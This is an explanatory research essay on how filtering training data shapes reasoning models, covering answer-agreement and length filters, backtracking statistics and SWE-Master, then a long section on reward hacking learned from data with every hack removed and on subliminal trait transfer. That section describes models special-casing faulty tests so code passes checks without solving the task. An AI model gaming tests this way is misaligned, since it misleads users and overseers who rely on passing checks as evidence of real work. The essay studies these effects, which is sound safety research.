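Agreement filtering favours problems that the model answers consistently, which tend to be easier. Unlike the pass-rate filters in Magistral and INTELLECT-2, it has no upper limit, so it keeps problems with eight identical answers. It also removes many incomplete or ambiguous problems, because different readings lead to different answers.

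A consistent answer can still be wrong. In the earlier problem about numbers divisible by neither 6 nor 10, suppose 60% of a model's solutions fail to add back the multiples of 30 and give 734. That answer has an 83% chance of appearing in at least four of eight solutions. If it is also the most frequent answer, the filter keeps the wrong solutions and removes any correct ones.

The Alice AI Team reports that agreement filtering improved performance but that the exact threshold mattered little. It gives no scores, so the size of the gain is unknown. The table suggests that the threshold should matter a lot for problems with middling agreement, since an answer that each solution has a 50% chance of reaching passes the filter 86% of the time at the lowest threshold and 14% at the highest. Few problems may fall in that range, or including them may make little difference to training.

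Some of the web pages contained answers, and the team tried rejecting solutions that disagreed with them. This lowered performance. Many disagreements came from errors in extracting the problem, such as a missing condition, so the check was rejecting correct solutions.

### Why short solutions weren't enough for AliceAI

The team also tested filtering by length. Training only on solutions shorter than 8,000 tokens substantially lowered performance, while removing short solutions had no negative effect or helped slightly. The final dataset therefore keeps the solutions longer than 8,000 tokens.

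Length could matter because long traces contain useful habits such as backtracking, checking results and setting subgoals. The team found that the number of times these habits appeared correlated closely with length. Selecting traces with backtracking gave only marginal gains beyond filtering by length, and selecting for checking or subgoals gave none.

The 8,000-token limit probably removes many hard problems entirely, which is a likely reason it does harm. The team found separately that training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered scores on hard benchmarks. The limit also reduces the amount of training text, and the report doesn't separate the two effects.

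### Correct traces are shorter and backtrack less

Among solutions to the same problem, the shorter ones are usually more accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight reasoning models answer each question 20 times. On three maths competitions, QwQ-32B's shortest trace was correct for 71.1% of problems on average, compared with 68.9% for a random trace and 56.7% for the longest. The gaps were larger for the other three models.

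The researchers also counted words that often signal backtracking, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but". The table shows the average count per trace on the maths problems, for all traces and for traces of similar length.

| Model | All lengths, correct | All lengths, wrong | 15,000–20,000 tokens, correct | 15,000–20,000 tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 261 | 299 |
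| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 352 | 244 | 351 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 285 | 353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 188 | 323 | 222 | 203 |

Correct traces backtrack less than wrong ones in nearly every length band for the first three models. On mathematics, however, the full-size DeepSeek-R1's correct traces backtrack more in six of seven bands. These correct traces still backtrack less overall because they are shorter. Filtering R1's maths traces for correct answers would therefore reduce backtracking mainly by favouring shorter traces.

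These counts are rough because "but" often doesn't indicate backtracking. Each length band also mixes different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, used a more detailed measure. They collected 100 traces by Qwen3-8B for each of 60 competition problems and had the same model score every line for signs of backtracking. Over 90% of correct traces contained at least one moderate backtrack, and the first one typically came earlier than in wrong traces. Correct and wrong traces differed most near the end. In the last twentieth of the traces for AIME 2024, 4% to 5% of the lines in correct traces were moderate backtracks, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones.

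An answer filter would therefore keep many traces that correct an early mistake but remove many that are still backtracking near the end. Training on wrong-answer traces, as in *Shape of Thought*, would probably expose a model to more late backtracking.

A moderate length limit also filters roughly for correctness. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi dropped outputs longer than 12,000 words, accuracy among the rest rose from 73.2% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 64.5% to 71.7% on AIME 2025. They report that a limit of 8,000 words lowered accuracy below the unfiltered level. But if these accuracies are simple averages over the kept outputs, the AIME 2024 figures are inconsistent. They imply that tightening the limit from 10,000 to 8,000 words removed 11% of all outputs, yet the correct outputs removed made up 15% of all outputs. The paper may instead average over problems and count those with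 no remaining outputs as failures.

### Short for the problem, or short overall

Yandex's results are compatible with the finding that shorter traces are more accurate, because that finding compares traces for the same problem, while Yandex's results compare traces across problems. Hassid and colleagues found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of questions as on the easiest third, even though correct traces within each third were usually shorter than wrong ones. On the hardest third of a science benchmark, correct traces were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models.

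The two projects also define "short" differently. QwQ-32B's shortest traces on the competition problems averaged about 10,100 tokens, so Yandex's 8,000-token limit would probably exclude many of them. Choosing the shortest trace for each problem keeps every problem in the dataset, whereas a fixed limit favours problems with short solutions.

A filter that checks answers can shorten the solutions in a dataset both by skewing it toward easy problems, which have short solutions, and by favouring the shorter solutions to each problem. The Uniform method from *DART-Math* would correct only the skew toward easy problems.

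### What SWE-Master filtered out

For agents that write software, length is often measured in turns. In each turn, the agent takes an action, such as running a test or editing a file, and sees the result. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, had two strong open-weight models make 3 to 12 attempts at each issue in four public collections, including SWE-Gym, then filtered the attempts for supervised fine-tuning:

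1. They discarded every attempt that failed the tests.
2. They discarded attempts longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, and those with invalid actions.
3. They discarded issues that the models always or never solved, keeping only successful attempts at the others.

Success became less common as the number of turns increased, and most successful attempts took 20 to 60 turns. Filtering out failures therefore removed many of the longest attempts before the length limit applied. The limit affected only about 5% of successful attempts. Song and colleagues imposed it because very long attempts could exhaust the computers' memory, not because they were worse examples. Those attempts may have included solutions to some of the hardest issues.

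After all three steps, the distribution of turns was smoother and had lost its long tail. The share from R2E-Gym, a collection of synthetic issues, also fell, from 53% of the successful attempts among the three collections that remained in the final dataset to 20% of the final examples.

Dropping the always-solved and never-solved issues raised the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 57.8%, compared with training on a random sample of all successful attempts. The model solved 18 more of the 500 tasks, which could partly be chance. The filter hardly changed the average number of turns (93.6 with it, 94.6 without) and reduced reasoning tokens by only about 1%.

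### Whether the trained model adopts the style

A filter can change a dataset's style without changing the trained model's style by the same amount. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained no model, so their results show only the change in the data. The same is true of the backtracking counts by Hassid and colleagues. Yandex trained models on filtered data but reports their performance, not whether they wrote longer traces or backtracked more.

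SWE-Master gives mixed evidence. Every training example had at most 100 turns and most of the successful attempts had far fewer, yet the trained model averaged about 94. Part of the difference arises because the model's average includes failed attempts, which tend to be long. As the training data grew from zero to about 60,000 examples, the average fell from about 115 turns to 94. The model may have copied the shorter attempts, or finished sooner because it was better at the tasks. Song and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the length limit, so the limit's effect is unknown.

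Later training can also reverse a change in style. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 111 turns and solved 61.4% of the tasks. It ran tests and edited files more often than before.

Hassid and colleagues tested directly whether a model adopts the length of its training traces. They had QwQ-32B answer 1,000 questions ten times each, then built one dataset from the shortest answers, one from the longest and one from randomly chosen answers. The table shows how Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on each dataset performed on the three maths competitions.

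| Training traces | 32B: average tokens | 32B: accuracy | 7B: average tokens | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 16,706 | 57.9% | 23,256 | 18.0% |
| Random | 17,729 | 56.3% | 24,686 | 18.2% |
| Longest | 18,094 | 56.0% | 25,586 | 16.8% |

Both models' output lengths followed the same order as the trace lengths in their training data, but the differences were small. Training on the shortest traces reduced output length by only 5.8% compared with training on random ones. The traces themselves probably differed much more, since QwQ-32B's shortest answers to competition problems were 31% shorter than random ones. All three datasets used the same questions, so this is good evidence that models partly adopt the selected length. The accuracy results are harder to interpret because shorter traces are also more likely to be correct.

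The best evidence on the choice between styles comes from Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* They trained models on grade-school maths problems with equal numbers of solutions in ordinary language and in Python code. Each problem had solutions in only one style in one dataset and in both styles in the other.

A model trained on problems that each had solutions in both styles stayed fairly balanced between them. When each problem had only one style, the model increasingly used a single style for each new problem, although the overall mix was still half and half. Its single-attempt accuracy kept improving, but its chance of finding a correct answer in many attempts eventually fell sharply.

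This matters for the second round of the two-style example, which assumes the trained model reproduces the filtered mix. A model might match the overall proportions while using only one style on any given problem. Filtering makes this more likely if it leaves some problems with no solutions in the rarer style. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the overall proportions, so their experiment doesn't show whether a dataset that is 67% style A would produce a model that uses style A 67% of the time.

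Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models learned from both direct solutions by DeepSeek-V3 and backtracking traces by DeepSeek-R1. They could still use either style, and the opening word of a response could switch between the two. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to longer traces with more checking, while "To" led to more direct ones.

The models often chose the less suitable style by default. They backtracked too much on simple questions about capital cities and too little on arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, where forcing them to start with a word such as "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't retrain the models on different mixtures, so their results show that models can acquire both styles, but not how the proportions in the data affect which one they choose.

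A model may still be able to produce a style it rarely uses. Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on part of MetaMathQA, and again the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell late in training. Choosing the first token of each attempt at random from the eight most likely recovered much of this loss without retraining. A developer running several rounds of rejection sampling could use the same method to find solutions in a style that earlier rounds had made rare.

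## Reward hacking learned from data with every hack removed

A filtered dataset can teach a model to reward hack even after every hack has been removed from it. Reward hacking means satisfying the check on a task while failing the task itself, for example by writing a program that recognises a test's input and returns the output the test expects. Learning to do this is more worrying than the effects of selecting for length or backtracking, which are fairly harmless. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only on honest solutions, and afterwards it hacked more often than before.

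### Honest solutions to a prompt that encouraged hacking

Each problem in the experiment asks for a short Python function and shows the model some tests, one of which is wrong. One problem asks for the smallest of three integers, but its first test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function returns 0 and fails that test. To pass, the function has to treat those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. Unlike the faulty tests in SWE-Gym, which were hidden from the model and decided its reward, the faulty test here is visible to the model and passing it earns no reward.

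Azarbal and colleagues built and used the dataset as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) telling it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong ones. A language model judged 28% of the resulting solutions to be hacks.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept one at random from those the judge considered honest. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem.
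3. They inspected the kept solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The dataset has only 146 examples.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, reasoning traces included, but left out the system prompt.

The inspection by hand was worthwhile because two or three hacks out of 146 would be 1.4% to 2.1%, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a model can learn to hack from training data in which only about 1.2% of the traces contain hacks. Another missed hack is possible, but it probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so they didn't need a judge to identify the hacks.

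### The same solutions with and without the prompt

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on held-out problems from the same collection. Hacking fell when Azarbal and colleagues trained on the honest solutions with the system prompt left in place.

They also trained models on hacks alone. When the prompt was left out of both runs, training on hacks produced more hacking than training on honest solutions. Removing the hacks therefore helped, but hacking still increased. Honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as hacks with the prompt, but that comparison is less fair because, as one reader of the post objected, a model trained on hacks with the prompt in place may mainly learn to hack when told to.

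The two runs on honest solutions used the same problems and answers, so the difference between them comes from the prompt, not from selection or correctness. As with any rejection sampling, the kept answers reflect the habits of the model that wrote them, in this case GPT-4o-mini instructed to pass the tests at any cost. The filter removed the hacks but left the other habits those instructions encouraged. Training without the prompt then taught the model to show these habits in response to ordinary requests.

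*Countdown-Code* reports roughly the reverse experiment. Its training prompts included an extra sentence hinting at a loophole in the tests, and two Qwen models learned to exploit it nearly 100% of the time. Without the sentence, they almost stopped. Those models trained on hacks, so the experiment isn't a direct replication, but it also suggests that a model can tie a behaviour to the prompt it trained with.

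### Reasoning about tests in the kept traces

Azarbal and colleagues had a language model examine the reasoning traces in the honest dataset. It found that 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong.

One of the suspicious traces is for a problem that asks for the smallest of three integers. It starts with Python's built-in minimum function, then notes that the first test expects 20 when the answer should be 0. It mentions adding a condition to work around the wrong expectation, but settles on implementing the correct logic first. The final program is one correct line. A more typical trace, for the sum of a geometric series, gives the formula, notes that a ratio of 1 needs separate treatment, and never mentions the tests. In a random sample of ten traces, Azarbal rated two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent.

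The proposed mechanism is that the model learns to reason about passing tests as well as to write honest answers, and that this reasoning later leads to hacks. Let s be the share of traces that state an intention to pass the tests, and h the share of those that end in a hack. If no other traces end in hacks, the hacking rate is

s × h.

The published percentages allow rough estimates of s and h. If 28% of the original solutions were hacks and 32% of the honest ones stated the intention, then s was about 51% and h about 55%. These estimates ignore the choice among ten solutions. The filter would have lowered s to 32%. But without the system prompt, GPT-4o-mini might state this intention in, for example, only 10% of its traces. Its hacking rate would then be 5.5%, and copying the dataset would raise s from 10% to 32%.

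Such traces end honestly in the dataset, so training on it should also lower h. In this example, hacking still increases overall unless h falls below about 17%. If a model starts with a high s, s has less room to increase, and the honest endings should matter more. If s started at 80%, copying the dataset would lower both s and h.

### Problems where hacking comes naturally

One reader suggested that the effect could come from which problems the filter keeps. On problems that don't lend themselves to hacking, talking about a hack without carrying it out may be the most hack-like thing a model can do. If the filter drops the problems where hacking is natural, the remaining data could push the model toward hacking, even though every answer is honest.

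This reader predicted, with 80% confidence, that keeping one honest solution per problem would at least halve the effect when other models trained on the data. Azarbal replied that the dataset already had one solution per problem, which the researchers had chosen from ten attempts. The reader had acknowledged that the explanation would fully apply only if the researchers had kept every honest solution.

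Choosing among ten attempts keeps many of the problems that the model often hacks. If the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, the problem has a 20% chance of entering the dataset with one attempt and an 89% chance with ten. If the model hacks it 95% of the time, the chances are 5% and 40%. Choosing among ten attempts therefore favors problems that discourage hacking much less than a simple filter does, but the most hackable problems are still underrepresented.

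The selection of problems can't be the whole explanation, because hacking fell when the model trained on the same problems with the system prompt in place. It could still contribute to the increase in hacking without the prompt. A run that skipped the choice among ten would show how much the selection of problems matters, but the post doesn't include one.

Another commenter questioned the claim that the training and test data came from the same distribution. The problems did, but the filter removed every hack from the training responses, while the model could hack at test time.

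### The same data in other models

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions, to test whether the effect depended on GPT-4o-mini learning from its own writing. Training without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with. The calculation above would lead us to expect this decrease in models that already reason about passing tests. In every model, training without the prompt still led to more hacking than training with it.

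The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the solutions. The researchers suggest that the visible reasoning about tests could affect any model, while subtler patterns in the text might affect only the model that produced it.

### Subliminal learning

The second possibility comes from *Subliminal Learning*, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when nothing in the output refers to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment, which resembles the one on hacking:

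1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

A student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal. Allowing only numbers is a stricter filter than removing hacks, because a list of numbers can't discuss cats. But the teacher's prompt slightly changes which digits the teacher writes, and the student learns to reproduce the change. Other researchers found that the effect disappears if training ignores the digits that teacher and student would predict differently.

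Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen with more animals but consider it fragile. It depends on LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

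The effect also depends on the prompt. In one experiment, the student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of its responses mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. With Qwen's usual system prompt, only 0.9% of the same student's responses did.

These findings don't settle whether subliminal learning contributed to the hacking. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we don't know whether GPT-4o-mini was trained with something like LoRA. A change of prompt between training and testing couldn't have hidden the effect, because Azarbal and colleagues tested the model both with the system prompt and without it, as in training.

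Reasoning traces consist mostly of ordinary language, so experiments with text are more relevant to them than experiments with numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased text under a prompt that gave it a favourite animal, and a second copy of the model was then trained on the paraphrases. Two of five preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all, even though two language model judges and a keyword filter had screened the paraphrases. No person checked them, so some may still have hinted at the animal.

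*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found similar transfer of a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a stricter filter on the paraphrases. Nief and colleagues had found no transfer through numbers in Llama 3.1, so text may carry some traits that numbers don't. But a preference for tigers is very different from a tendency to hack tests, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* leaves open whether traits that matter for safety transfer similarly.

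### Training on the answers alone

The simplest way to separate the two routes would be to train only on the final programs, without the reasoning traces. If hacking still rose, something in the honest code would have to be responsible. If it didn't, the traces would be the likely cause, but the effect could come from their visible talk about tests, subliminal patterns in them, or both. Having a different model rewrite the traces would help to separate those two. Azarbal agreed that both experiments would be valuable, but the post includes neither.

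A third experiment would keep the traces but choose ones that don't mention tests. Azarbal predicted that halving the number of mentions would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The figure is smaller for GPT-4o-mini because subliminal learning may contribute to the effect there.

Longer training or more examples might also bring hacking back down. With 146 examples, the model may have learned to talk about tests before it learned that such talk should end in an honest solution. The experiment didn't vary the size of the dataset.

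### How far the result extends

Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version. They also deliberately created the conditions for it by asking for hacks and then hiding the request during training. They say this is "almost certainly not" why frontier models hack today. They worry that other kinds of training might also make a model think more about hacking, even if a perfect detector removed every hack.

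A larger experiment found little hacking after filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding traces from stronger models. With every hack filtered out of the traces, the model hacked on less than roughly 5% of tasks, so the filtered data raised its hacking rate by at most about five percentage points. The two experiments differ in models, tasks and data sources, so they don't show which difference matters. The missing system prompt could plausibly explain the different results, since a developer who collects traces under ordinary instructions has no such request to leave out.

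Azarbal has since argued that a model that cheats on an evaluation plausibly, but not certainly, earned rewards for cheating during training. It might instead have learned persistence from tasks with entirely correct rewards, then cheated when it met a task it couldn't solve honestly.
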